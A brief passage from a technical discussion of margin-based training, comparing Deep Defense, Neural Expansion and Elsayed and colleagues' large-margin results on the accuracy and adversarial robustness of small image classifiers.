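Some small networks are exceptions. In Wu and Yu's comparison, a margin-based method called Deep Defense raised a small convolutional network's CIFAR-10 accuracy from 76.6% to 79.1%, and also raised its accuracy under attack. Deep Defense further trains an existing network, so the extra training may explain part of the gain. *Neural Expansion* also reported small gains in accuracy from increasing the distance to the boundary in random directions, rather than the shortest distance to it.

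Elsayed and colleagues found that training for large margins helped when training examples were few or mislabelled. This is stronger evidence that margins can help generalization, though input margins probably don't by themselves. Penalizing small margins at all layers worked better than penalizing them only at the input, and adversarial training, which acts on the input, brought no benefit on the same tasks.
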